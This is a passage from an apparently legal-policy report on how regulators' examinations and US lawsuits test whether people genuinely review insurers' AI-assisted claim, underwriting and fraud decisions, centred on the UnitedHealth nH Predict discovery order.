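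The working group discussed the request at a meeting in December 2025. Amanda Theisen, an Iowa regulator, accepted that such systems might not make decisions but said they influence decisions and should stay in scope, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Mary Block of Vermont agreed. Dan Bumpus of Virginia noted that the 2023 bulletin already defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy. The group left the scope unchanged.

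The regulators were right about this, at least for claims. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and Cigna says that its medical directors decide the claims that PxDx lists. Under the life insurers' wording, both companies could have argued that their tools were outside the examination because a person signs the denials. An examiner needs to find out whether that person has a real part in the decision, so the signature cannot be grounds for exempting the tool.

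The insurers' worry about breadth was still reasonable. At the same meeting, Mathis suggested that an insurer could list its use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant under "other". The working group also agreed that, in Exhibit A, models that automate or augment decisions about customers count as having direct consumer impact. A system augments a decision if it suggests an answer or advises the person deciding, and only supports it if it provides information without a suggestion.

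Software that condenses a patient's medical record for a reviewer would probably count as support, so it could be left out of the columns that attract the most attention. But a summary that omits a fall can lead a doctor to a denial, just as a recommendation can. An examiner who cares about human review should ask about these tools separately.

Version 7.0 lets regulators exclude generalized linear models, fixed formulas and rule-based systems, on the grounds that insurers' rate filings already give regulators enough oversight. Insurers wanted the exclusion to be automatic, but the working group kept it discretionary. The reasoning works for pricing formulas, but rate filings don't cover programs that compare procedure codes with diagnosis codes and list claims for denial. A state that excluded every rule-based system would miss the kind of software that led to the Cigna lawsuits.

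### Burden, confidentiality and overlap

Insurers feared having to answer the same questions for many states. The life insurers' council wanted regulators to accept any answer given in the past 12 months and to drop Exhibit D entirely. Bumpus objected that an insurer's operations can change too quickly for old answers to be reliable. As a compromise, regulators may accept an earlier answer if it is still current and applicable. Version 7.0 also reduces the work by limiting Exhibit D to data used in high-risk models, which gives insurers another reason to rate a model below "high".

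The council asked regulators to promise the confidentiality protections of two NAIC model laws. Block replied that not every state had enacted them, so protection should come from the law of the state requesting the information. The property insurers' association was more worried about rate filings, since many states give them little confidentiality. The regulators removed product reviews and form filings from the document. According to Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive An NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, they also planned to use their examination powers to keep pilot answers confidential. The states that sent a separate questionnaire would need to cite legal authority for keeping the answers private. Confidentiality also keeps customers from seeing what their insurer told the regulator about its reviewers.

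Insurers also objected to using one tool for both market conduct examinations, which concern customers, and financial examinations, which concern the insurer's solvency. The council proposed separate tools. Matt Gendron of Rhode Island answered that the financial risk and the harm to customers are inseparable, and Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff said that regulators lacked the resources for two tools now but might split the tool later. Gendron's point is persuasive, since an insurer that wrongly denies thousands of claims may eventually have to pay them.

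The council also wanted the pilot to be voluntary and free of penalties. Trade groups for life, health, property, mutual and reinsurance companies signed a joint letter asking for a voluntary pilot, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Arizona's Barbara Richardson agreed that participation should be optional but resisted a general promise of no compliance findings. Such a promise could have let an insurer disclose unlawful denials during the pilot without consequence. By February, the regulators were saying that a state could make participation mandatory.

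### Colorado and New York test the results

Colorado has gone beyond guidance with a 2021 statute that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. Under the state's governance regulation, insurers must keep an inventory of these tools with version numbers, record why they changed them, monitor their performance and have a process for consumers' complaints. The regulation has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to private motor and health insurers since October 2025. Mondaq's October article says that Colorado has yet to adopt implementing rules. That cannot be right for the governance regulation, but it may be for the companion regulation on testing.

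Colorado's September 2023 draft of that testing rule would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates across groups. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more would have triggered further tests to find which data caused it. If an insurer approved 90% of 5,000 applicants from one group and 82% of 5,000 from another, it would have refused 400 more people in the second group. That gap would have triggered further tests even if an underwriter had reviewed every refusal and found each one reasonable.

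New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, interprets existing state law as it applies to AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing, even where they only contribute to the decision. An insurer should check whether using them disproportionately affects a protected group, whether it has a lawful and fair reason, and whether a less discriminatory method would serve the same purpose. When it refuses an applicant, it must give specific reasons and cannot withhold them because a vendor's algorithm is proprietary. Like Colorado's rules, the letter is mostly about whether the results are fair, so a New York insurer could comply and still have little evidence of what any underwriter considered.

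### Federal audits of Medicare Advantage plans

CMS audits of these plans differ from state examinations mainly in how CMS chooses files. A plan submits a list, which CMS calls a universe, of all its coverage decisions and appeals from a set period. Auditors use the dates on the list to check whether the plan met its deadlines, then select cases and have the plan's staff open the files on a shared screen. The auditors can ask what information the doctor had when she decided. Since 2024, CMS has also used audits to check whether plans follow its coverage rule.

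In older versions of the list, the plan marked yes or no for whether a physician or other appropriate professional had reviewed each medical necessity denial. A plan with careful doctors and a plan whose doctors signed denials in batches could both mark yes every time, so only the sampled files could show a difference.

Plans must keep records for ten years, so auditors can review an old decision if the plan recorded it properly. CMS can fine a plan up to $25,000 per affected member, before inflation adjustments, and can also suspend enrolment or end the contract. Plans learn of audits in advance, which gives them time to find and repair bad files, as some insurers did while preparing for the inspector general's 2022 study.

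### What thousands of files reveal

The man with the broken hip has one letter with one doctor's name on it. An examiner can ask his plan for every decision to end a nursing-facility stay that year, including who reviewed it, when the reviewer opened the file and decided, and the end date the software forecast. If the plan ended 900 of 1,000 stays on the forecast date, the examiner has strong evidence that reviewers were following the forecast, a pattern the patient could not have found in his own file.

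The same list can expose batch sign-off, since a doctor who signs 180 denials in the same minute cannot have read the medical record for each one. It can also show denials rising from 12% to 19% of requests in the week after a software update. If the mix of patients stayed the same and reviewers did not overrule the software any more often, the update probably caused the increase and the reviewers let it through.

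Examiners can sort decisions only by the data the insurer stored. If the insurer's system keeps the decision time but overwrites the software's recommendation, nobody can calculate how often reviewers overrode it. A random sample can also miss a rare fault. If a faulty rule produces 1% of an insurer's denials, a random sample of 100 denials has a 37% chance of including none of them. At an insurer with 40,000 denials, that rule may have wronged 400 customers. Self-funded employer plans mostly fall outside state market conduct rules, so a state examiner may see only part of what a large health insurer does.

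Many of the standards in a market conduct examination are also procedural. An insurer can send every denial letter on time, with a specific reason and the right policy term, and still be wrong about the patient. To catch such errors, the regulator needs clinicians to decide a sample of the cases again, and they cost more than examiners who check dates and letters.

Review times and override rates also cannot show whether a reviewer who always agrees with the software is checking it. A test with planted errors can, but none of the exhibits in version 5.0 requires an insurer to have run one.

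## What must an insurer disclose in a lawsuit, and how far do its records count as proof?

Customers who sue can get some of the records that examiners see through discovery. In this stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. In federal court, a party can demand anything that is relevant to a legal claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. The records a customer can get therefore depend on what she sues over. A customer who alleges that her insurer broke a promise about who decides insurance claims can ask how it decides all customers' claims, while one who only wants a single bill paid may get little more than her own file.

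### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

The best example involving AI so far is *Lokken*. The plaintiffs' surviving claims are that UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. They asked for seven categories of documents and information that UnitedHealth had refused to provide in full. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on all seven on March 9, 2026 (*Order*, 2026).

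| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | It may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A. Claims policies | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and all documents discussing nH Predict | Documents on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, or on compliance with general medical standards |
| B. Development of nH Predict | Its design goals, expected benefits, approval and use, and its developers' names | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
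| C. Finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and projected savings on them | Its general value, revenue and profits |
| D. Investigations | Government investigations of nH Predict or other AI used on claims for care after hospital | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| E. Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
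| F. Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| G. People | Contact details of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 class members, and the names of everyone who trained staff on nH Predict | Contact details of staff for the rest of the class |

UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from before July 1, 2019, because it had not yet started using nH Predict. Elkins replied that the plaintiffs could compare the periods before and after to look for changes in its practices. She cited Senate investigators' finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled, from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to the *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026).

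A weakness of this comparison is that naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth on the same day UnitedHealth started using the tool, so denials could have risen because of naviHealth's staff and policies. Records from rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals would help separate the two explanations, since naviHealth also manages those stays but says it does not use nH Predict for them. If denials rose just as sharply there, the tool would be a less likely cause. Elkins refused to order disclosure of those records because UnitedHealth had provided a sworn statement that the tool played no part in those stays, and the plaintiffs had no evidence against it.

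She also found that the source code and data were not relevant to the contract claims. This makes sense in *Lokken* because the question is who made the decisions. The code could show how nH Predict arrived at 16 days, but not whether a doctor then looked at the patient. Source code might be relevant in a lawsuit over whether a pricing model discriminates or a forecast was reasonable. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, policyholders' lawyers at Cohen Ziffer recommend asking for training data in bad faith cases, because software that optimises payouts may support the claim.

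Documents on staff incentives may be the most useful. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. When they cannot establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Coordinators also use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews, although UnitedHealth says they set the dates using their own clinical judgment. A coordinator therefore influences which files reach a doctor and when. If managers discipline coordinators for letting stays run past nH Predict's forecast, as the plaintiffs allege, the forecast could affect denials even if no medical director sees it.

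Judges in other insurance cases also limit such requests to the relevant staff. In a US government lawsuit alleging Medicare billing fraud, a judge ordered Elevance to produce the incentive criteria for 27 employees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Justice Department can question former Elevance exec in Medicare Advantage fraud case*.

Lawyers should check the *Lokken* order itself, because summaries of it can be wrong. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that Elkins denied the requests on finances and staff incentives, but she granted part of each. The order is unclear about whether UnitedHealth must produce internal investigations of nH Predict. It probably must, unless they are privileged, because the only investigations Elkins excluded concern other tools, and category A covers all documents that discuss nH Predict.

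UnitedHealth objected that one of the plaintiffs' questions wrongly assumed that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Elkins did not decide whether it does, leaving that argument for later in the case. UnitedHealth has said in sworn statements that only physicians deny care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. If an insurer could withhold documents because it denied the allegation, customers could not test its denial.

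### Why eight files were not enough

In August 2025, UnitedHealth had tried to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the care of the eight named plaintiffs. The plaintiffs would get expert evidence and documents about other members only if their own claims survived summary judgment. Elkins (2025) refused in *Order*. She reasoned that the plan would save money only if UnitedHealth won summary judgment, and that if it lost, the plaintiffs would have to go through discovery and summary judgment twice. She also expected endless arguments over whether a document concerned the eight plaintiffs or the whole class, since many would concern both.

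UnitedHealth's argument was partly reasonable, because discovery about a whole class is expensive and judges sometimes take a narrow question first if the answer could end the case. But UnitedHealth wanted to litigate the eight plaintiffs' entire case first, and it had resisted discovery since the case began. It has since disputed that it wanted to limit the first stage to the named plaintiffs, though its brief, which Elkins quoted, described the question as "related to the named Plaintiffs' care".

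The refusal means that UnitedHealth has to defend its general practice as well as eight decisions. With only eight files, it might have shown that a doctor wrote sensible notes in each, and the plaintiffs would have had nothing to compare them with. Evidence on staff targets and thousands of decisions could show whether such notes were rare or normal. If UnitedHealth's doctors do review each patient individually, this evidence should help the company.

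The plaintiffs can test this by contacting the staff involved with the 300 class members and asking how they decided. But Elkins's order does not specify how to choose the 300. A random selection would support conclusions about the class, while a selection by either side might not. The order also requires only contact details for this group, so the plaintiffs still need the files, and UnitedHealth has offered a sample.

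Challenging a practice can also make a class action easier to bring. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Federal Court Certifies Class Action Against Blue Cross Blue Shield of Montana* explains that customers overcame the usual problem of differences between patients by alleging that the insurer's claim-review policy was illegal on its face.

### After the April deadline

Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce the documents, then extended the deadline to April 29. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*, reports that by early April the company said it had reviewed more than 40,000 documents and produced over 60,000 pages. It still missed the new deadline for some of the most important material. The plaintiffs did not object to another extension, and Elkins (2026), in *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, gave the company until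 May 6 for documents about the government investigations and the staff involved in the 300 members' cases, and until May 20 for the disciplinary records.

The dispute then turned to whether members had overpaid. In March the plaintiffs had asked for the bids that UnitedHealth submits to Medicare each year to set the price of its plans. They argue that members paid too much because they did not get the clinician review that UnitedHealth had promised. The plaintiffs needed the complete bids to calculate that overpayment, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). UnitedHealth replied in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) that many members pay no premium and that the filed rate doctrine bars the overpayment theory. That doctrine generally prevents customers from using ordinary state-law claims to challenge a price that a regulator has approved.

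On September 1, Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence to its answer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She did not decide whether the defence was right. If it succeeds, the plaintiffs could prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise and still lose their main way of calculating damages for the whole class.

As of August 10, neither side had questioned a fact witness under oath. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) required the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class by December 31, 2026, and the parties to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in September Elkins gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose other changes to the schedule.

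### Benefit suits and bad faith suits

A member of an employer plan who sues under ERISA for an unpaid benefit usually gets far less disclosure than a plaintiff in an ordinary lawsuit. The judge mainly reads the administrative record, which is the set of documents the plan's administrator had when it made its final decision. The member normally has to put her own doctor's evidence into that record during the internal appeal, because the judge may refuse to consider it later.

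Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), the judge decides the claim afresh unless the plan gives the administrator discretion. If it does, the judge asks only whether the administrator's decision was reasonable. Some states forbid terms that grant this discretion in certain insurance policies, but those laws generally do not apply to self-funded plans. In *MetLife v. Glenn* (2008), the Court told judges to consider the conflict of interest when the same company decides claims and pays them.

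Members can sometimes get documents from outside the record about a conflict of interest or a serious flaw in the procedure, but judges differ on how much they allow. So if the insurer keeps its log of opened documents in a separate system and leaves it out of the record, the judge may never see it. That could hurt a careful insurer, but it could also protect a careless one, since a short denial with a plausible reason may look reasonable if the judge can't see that the reviewer spent four seconds on it.

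In Roggenkamp's lawsuit over spinal surgery, the judges decided whether Cigna's reasons for one denial fitted his plan. Cigna has had to disclose far more in *Kisting-Leung*, where the surviving ERISA claim challenges its process. A member who suspects that nobody reviewed her claim therefore has good reason to challenge the process as well as the denial, if her plan promised a review.

In a bad faith suit, the customer can usually obtain the whole claims file, including internal notes and messages, and question the adjuster under oath. Suppose a home insurer refuses to pay for water damage because a pipe had leaked for months. In a suit over coverage alone, the main question is how long the pipe leaked, and the insurer could win even if its adjuster never looked at the photographs of the damage. A customer who alleges bad faith can ask what the adjuster knew when he refused the claim, whether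 software recommended the refusal, and how his employer measured his work. In many states her bad faith claim still fails if the policy did not cover the damage, although some states allow a separate claim for poor claims handling.

### Privilege and trade secrets

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an insurer sends its lawyers a log of when a medical director opened a file, that does not make the log privileged. Work product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares for litigation. An insurer that withholds documents on either ground in federal court must describe them well enough for the other side to contest the withholding.

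Claims handling often mixes legal advice with ordinary business. If a lawyer investigates a fire and recommends denying the claim, some of that work is an adjuster's job. In *Cedell v. Farmers* (2013), Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that when a customer sues her own insurer for bad faith, judges should presume that attorney-client privilege does not cover the handling of the claim. The insurer can rebut the presumption by showing that its lawyer was giving legal advice rather than investigating or evaluating the claim. Other states give insurers more protection. In ERISA cases, some federal appeals courts also bar plan administrators from using privilege to keep members from seeing legal advice about running the plan, but the courts disagree on whether this applies to insurers.

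If an insurer's lawyers commission a blind re-review of its reviewers' work so they can advise on legal risk, the results may be privileged. But the insurer generally cannot tell a jury that the re-review found few errors and then refuse to show how it chose the files. An insurer that hopes to use these tests as proof should run them as routine quality control and expect to disclose the bad results too.

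Trade secrets have weaker protection. A judge can order an insurer to disclose one under a protective order, which restricts who may see it and for what purpose. For source code, the judge might allow only the other side's lawyers and experts to inspect it, on a computer with no internet connection. Elkins excluded nH Predict's code because she found it irrelevant, so her ruling gives little help to an insurer whose only objection is secrecy.

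A protective order also might not keep a document secret through trial. In *Kisting-Leung*, the *Scheduling Order* (2025) lets a magistrate judge approve confidentiality terms for discovery, but Judge Drozd decides separately whether to seal documents used in major motions or at trial. An insurer that relies on its review logs in its defense may therefore have to make them public.

### Records held by vendors

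The vendor that runs an insurer's software often holds the logs. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 requires a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". An insurer generally has control of the vendor's logs if its contract entitles it to copies. Some federal courts also find control if the insurer could get the records in practice. If the insurer lacks control, the customer can subpoena the vendor, but the vendor may have already deleted the data.

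A small insurer that rents a fraud model may have no copy of the version that scored a claim two years ago, and the vendor has little reason to spend money finding it for someone else's lawsuit. This was less of a problem in *Lokken*, where the plaintiffs sued the vendor, naviHealth, along with its parent company.

### Are chats with AI privileged?

In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in New York, a federal judge ruled in February 2026 that a defendant's chats with an AI program were not privileged. The program's terms let its developer share the chats with others, including the government, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality, according to the National Law Review article. He had also used the program without his lawyers' direction.

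That month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan took a different approach in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over her AI materials about the case. He treated them as work product, a protection a person generally loses by disclosing the material to an opponent, and regarded the AI program as a tool. The two rulings concern different people and partly different protections, and neither binds other judges.

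Privilege is easier to judge for most insurance decisions. If a medical director pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot and asks for reasons to end the stay, she is not seeking legal advice or preparing for a lawsuit, so the chat would probably not be privileged, even if the chatbot's provider promised confidentiality. The chat could also be important evidence. A request to "check whether this patient still needs daily therapy" suggests that she was still deciding, while "write a denial," sent a minute after she denied the claim, suggests that the software supplied the reasons afterward.

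### Keeping the logs

An insurer must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A single denial does not usually trigger this duty, but a letter from the patient's lawyer threatening to sue almost certainly does. The insurer then has to suspend automatic deletion of the relevant records, including the software's output, model versions and any chats. If it deletes viewing logs every 90 days and receives the letter on day 60, it has 30 days to stop the deletion.

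Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic records. It applies only if the insurer should have preserved the records, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the customer's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to cure the harm, such as letting her tell the jury about the missing log. The judge must find that the insurer intended to deprive her of the evidence before presuming that the log was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, or deciding the case against the insurer. State courts have their own rules, and some allow an unfavourable inference when the insurer was only careless.

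The requirement of intent protects insurers from losing a case because of one technical mistake. But it gives them a weak incentive to keep good logs, since an insurer that carelessly loses them faces milder consequences than one that deliberately destroys them. The rule also does not penalize an insurer for never creating a log, such as a record of which pages the reviewer opened. Only other laws, or the insurer's own need for proof, would make it create one.

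### How a log becomes evidence

If the plan that ended the hip patient's stay wants to use its log at trial, it must first authenticate the log, which means producing enough evidence that the log is what the plan says it is. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the plan can do this by describing its logging system and showing that the system produces accurate results. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying, and can certify a copy by comparing its hash with the original's.

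The plan may also have to deal with the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true. Federal judges often hold that a timestamp generated by a computer is not hearsay because no person made a statement. The doctor's typed finding that "the wound has closed" is a person's statement, so the plan needs an exception. The usual one is Rule 803(6), for business records. The plan must show that:

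- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time;
- the plan kept it in the course of its regular business;
- making such a record was the plan's regular practice.

The judge can still exclude the record if the patient shows that its source or the way the plan made it is untrustworthy. If software drafted the finding, the patient can argue that the doctor may have known nothing about the wound when she approved the text. The patient can use the same record against the plan without the exception, because the rules let a party use an opponent's own statements.

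Records written for a lawsuit do not normally qualify as business records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a railway could not use its engineer's account of an accident as a business record, because the company's business was running trains and the report was mainly for litigation. A finding the doctor typed before issuing the denial is therefore much more likely to be admitted than an explanation she wrote after the patient sued.

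Some records also need an expert to interpret them. A log can show that 900 of 1,000 stays ended on the forecast date, but a statistician may have to explain how often that would happen if doctors decided independently. Under Rule 702, the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The hearsay and authentication rules matter much less in an ordinary ERISA benefits suit, where the judge reviews the administrator's record.

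### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts' rule-makers have proposed a new Rule of Evidence 707 for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. If Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human witness, the machine's output would have to meet that rule's reliability standard. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule-makers published the proposal in August 2025 over the Justice Department's objection, and the public could comment until February 2026. The rule is not in force and could not take effect before December 2027, even if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress does not intervene.

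Rule 707 would matter if a plan offered a model's 16-day forecast to prove that the patient needed only 16 days of care. The plan would have to justify the model's method, as a doctor giving that opinion would have to justify hers. The rule would probably not apply if the patient offered the forecast only to show what the reviewer saw before denying the claim, because the forecast's accuracy would not matter for that purpose. It should also not affect a routine log of when someone opened a file, since the log is not an expert opinion.

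One objection to the rule is that Rule 702 already deals with most unreliable software, because parties usually need an expert to explain it. Another is that the rule could encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert by suggesting that this is acceptable. But without a rule like this, an insurer could try to present a model's prediction as an ordinary business record, and the patient would have nobody to cross-examine about how the model works.

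### Why a log needs a witness

Suppose the log shows that the medical director opened the hip patient's therapy notes at 14:02 and closed them at 14:07, and the plan's engineer testifies that the system records times correctly. The jury can conclude that someone using the director's account had the notes open for five minutes. But the engineer doesn't know whether the director read them, understood them or weighed them against Medicare's rule.

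The medical director can testify about that, and the patient's lawyer can test her answers. If the log shows that she also opened two other patients' files between 14:02 and 14:07, he can ask which file she was reading. If the notes describe a fall that her decision does not mention, he can ask why it made no difference. She has an interest in defending the decision, so the jury does not have to believe her.

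The reviewer may also have forgotten the patient. The denials in *Lokken* run from 2022 to March 2024, and as of August 2026 nobody had questioned the doctors under oath. A reviewer who has decided thousands of cases since then may be able to describe only her usual practice. Judges can admit evidence of a habit under Rule 406, but "I always read the therapy notes" is less convincing than a finding about this patient that she wrote the day she decided the case.

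The log is stronger evidence against an insurer than for one. If it is complete and shows that nobody opened the therapy notes before the denial, the doctor's claim to have considered them is hard to believe unless she learned their contents some other way, such as from a summary. If she relied on a summary, the insurer would need a witness to explain what it contained.

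## How does the proof differ for underwriting and fraud decisions?

The medical director in the hip case had to find facts about one patient. An underwriter may have no facts to find, because an insurer's guideline can require a refusal based on a score alone. A fraud investigator usually has to find more than a doctor does, since refusing a claim for fraud generally means proving what the customer knew.

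### Underwriting law is mostly about notice

In most of the United States, an insurer may refuse an applicant or charge her more without anyone looking at her application. The law mostly governs what the insurer must tell her afterwards.

The main federal rule is in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It applies when an insurer uses a consumer report, meaning information that a company collects about people and sells for purposes such as credit and insurance. Credit reports are the familiar kind, but the industry's shared file on earlier life insurance applications also counts. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission took the same view of the prescription histories that two companies were selling to insurers. If a report leads an insurer to refuse or cancel cover, raise the price or reduce the benefits, it must send an adverse-action notice that includes:

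- the name, address and telephone number of the company that supplied the report;
- a statement that this company did not make the decision and cannot explain it;
- the customer's right to a free copy of the report within 60 days, and to dispute errors in it;
- the credit score, if the insurer used one, and the main factors that lowered it.

The insurer does not have to say whether a person or a program made the decision.

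The Supreme Court narrowed this duty in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007). An insurer owes the notice only if using the report led to a worse result than ignoring it would have. Suppose a motor insurer quotes a new customer $1,100. If a neutral credit score would have produced $1,000, she should get a notice. If the neutral score also produces $1,100, the insurer owes her no notice, even though an excellent score would have lowered the price to $900. The insurer can prove which is true by recalculating the price with the neutral score, so it needs the rating program and the data as they stood that day, not an underwriter's recollection. Most courts that have considered the question also hold that only government agencies can enforce the notice duty, so an applicant who never got a notice usually can't sue over it.

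State laws go further in requiring reasons. More than a dozen states have adopted some version of an NAIC model act on insurance information and privacy. Under the model act, an insurer that refuses an applicant must give its specific reasons or tell her how to get them. On request, it must also disclose the information behind those reasons. It may not refuse someone solely because of another insurer's refusal or an entry in the industry's shared file, but it may investigate further on either basis.

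Many states have a separate rule for credit information in home and motor insurance. The insurer may not refuse, cancel or decline to renew a policy solely because of credit information, and it must describe up to four main factors in plain language. The word "solely" is easier to satisfy here than in Nebraska's law on medical denials, because the insurer has to consider another factor, such as the age of the roof, and software can do that without a person.

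### The guideline as the criterion

Home and motor insurers generally have to file their prices and rating rules with the state and then charge what they filed. Suppose a filed rule adds 20% for a roof more than 15 years old, and a model estimates from aerial images that a customer's roof is 18 years old. If the roof is really 8 years old, the insurer has applied the correct rule to the wrong age, and a builder's invoice will prove it. The underwriter has no discretion over the surcharge, so even a careful review helps only if she checks the roof's age.

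Insurers' guidelines on whom to accept are harder for customers to see than the terms of an employer health plan, which members can read. Some states require home and motor insurers to file these guidelines or hand them over on request, often in confidence. Life insurers' guidelines are mostly internal. A refused applicant usually can't read the rule that excluded her unless she sues.

Models can also leave it unclear whether the insurer followed its guideline. Claims Journal describes tools that find warning signs traditional underwriting misses, such as irregular patterns of reported claims or an unusual repair history, and can identify risks that would have looked acceptable under older guidelines. An insurer may have good reason to refuse a house with these signs. But if the written guideline accepts the house and the underwriter declines it because of the model, the insurer can't claim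 that she applied the guideline. To rely on the guideline for such refusals, it first has to add the model, its version and the cut-off score to the guideline, and file the change where the state requires it.

### An applicant who scores 86

Suppose a 45-year-old woman applies for life insurance and gets a risk score of 86 out of 100. The model gives heavy weight to her prescription for spironolactone, which doctors use for heart failure but also for high blood pressure and acne. An underwriter receives the file, writes "score upheld" and declines her. How much that note proves about human review depends on the underwriting guideline.

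| The guideline | What the insurer has to prove | Is "score upheld" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Decline everyone above 80 | The rule was in force, the score was 86 and the data were hers | Yes, if the insurer saved the model and the data |
| Above 80, decline if medical records confirm a listed condition | The records confirm a listed condition | No |
| Above 80, the underwriter decides on the whole file | Reasons drawn from the file, and similar treatment of similar applicants | No |

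If the guideline declines everyone above 80, the underwriter's review is a formality, and the insurer would do better to say so. The insurer's real task is to check that the prescriptions belong to this applicant and not to someone with the same name.

If the guideline requires a listed condition, the useful evidence is a finding about her heart. A good entry might read: "Heart failure diagnosed 2023, ejection fraction 30% (cardiologist, page 2). Guideline section 4.2: decline below 35%." Ejection fraction is the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Anyone with the cardiologist's letter can check the number. If the letter says she takes the drug for acne, the guideline gives no reason to refuse her because of it, whatever the score.

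An insurer that lets underwriters decide on the whole file has the hardest time proving that a person reviewed the decision. Suppose 200 applicants with scores above 80 reached underwriters last year and 30 of them got policies. The insurer should be able to show how a refused applicant differs from those 30. To do that, it needs written reasons for the acceptances as well as the refusals, and underwriters have less cause to explain an acceptance in writing.

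The adverse-action notice would help her only a little. It would name the company that sold her prescription history, and she could order a copy, which would list spironolactone. But she does take the drug, so she has no error to dispute. The mistake is in what the model inferred from it. She would need the specific reasons that some states require, and even then "prescription history" might not tell her which drug mattered. The insurer could check by running the model again without spironolactone. If her score fell from 86 to 61, the letter should name the drug.

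### When every file follows the rule

Suppose 10,000 people from each of two racial groups apply, and the insurer refuses 400 from one group and 900 from the other. An auditor rereads all 1,300 refusals and finds that the underwriters applied the guideline correctly every time. The audit is good evidence that nobody broke the rule, but it can't show whether the rule, or the data behind the score, puts one group at a disadvantage, because that requires comparing the groups. The underwriters couldn't have noticed the problem either, since each saw a few files a day and probably did not know the applicants' race.

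Individual files matter more when a customer alleges that an underwriter treated her worse on purpose. The best evidence may be the file of a similar applicant whom the same underwriter accepted. In a complaint that a neutral rule has an unequal effect, which lawyers call disparate impact, the evidence is mainly statistical.

The gap of 500 refusals doesn't by itself show whether the insurer broke the law. State insurance laws mostly forbid *unfair* discrimination, which usually means treating people differently although they present the same risk. The insurer may answer that people in the second group die earlier on average, and it can test that claim statistically. Suppose the model predicts 50 deaths over ten years among the accepted applicants from each group, and 50 people die in the first group but only 30 in the second. The score then overstates the second group's risk, and the insurer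 probably refused too many of its members. If 50 die in both groups, the insurer's defense is much stronger. Life insurers wait years for such results and rarely record race, which is why Colorado's draft testing rule started from approval rates and estimated race.

Evidence about individuals can decide a contract claim. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit decertified a class covering the owners of 90,000 used vehicles, who had challenged how State Farm valued cars it wrote off. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026) reports that the judges held 10–7 that State Farm had a right to offer evidence that it paid individual owners fair market value. Proof that an owner was paid fairly fully answers that owner's claim. Similar proof about individual files doesn't answer a discrimination claim based on a pattern, because an insurer can follow its procedures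 in every file and still produce the pattern.

### What a fraud score can prove

Fraud software mostly finds claims that deserve a closer look. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 16 fraudulent claims and 98 honest ones. The flags are a good way to choose which claims to investigate, but refusing all 114 would mean rejecting about six honest claims for every fraudulent one.

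A special investigation unit, a team that handles suspected fraud, usually carries out the investigation. Many states require insurers to have such a unit or a written anti-fraud plan, and to report suspected fraud to a state bureau. Adjusters refer claims to the unit using lists of warning signs, such as an increase in cover a month before a fire, a receipt for every item, or pressure for a quick cash settlement. Software scores many of the same signs. All of them can have innocent explanations, such as needing money quickly to replace a burned kitchen.

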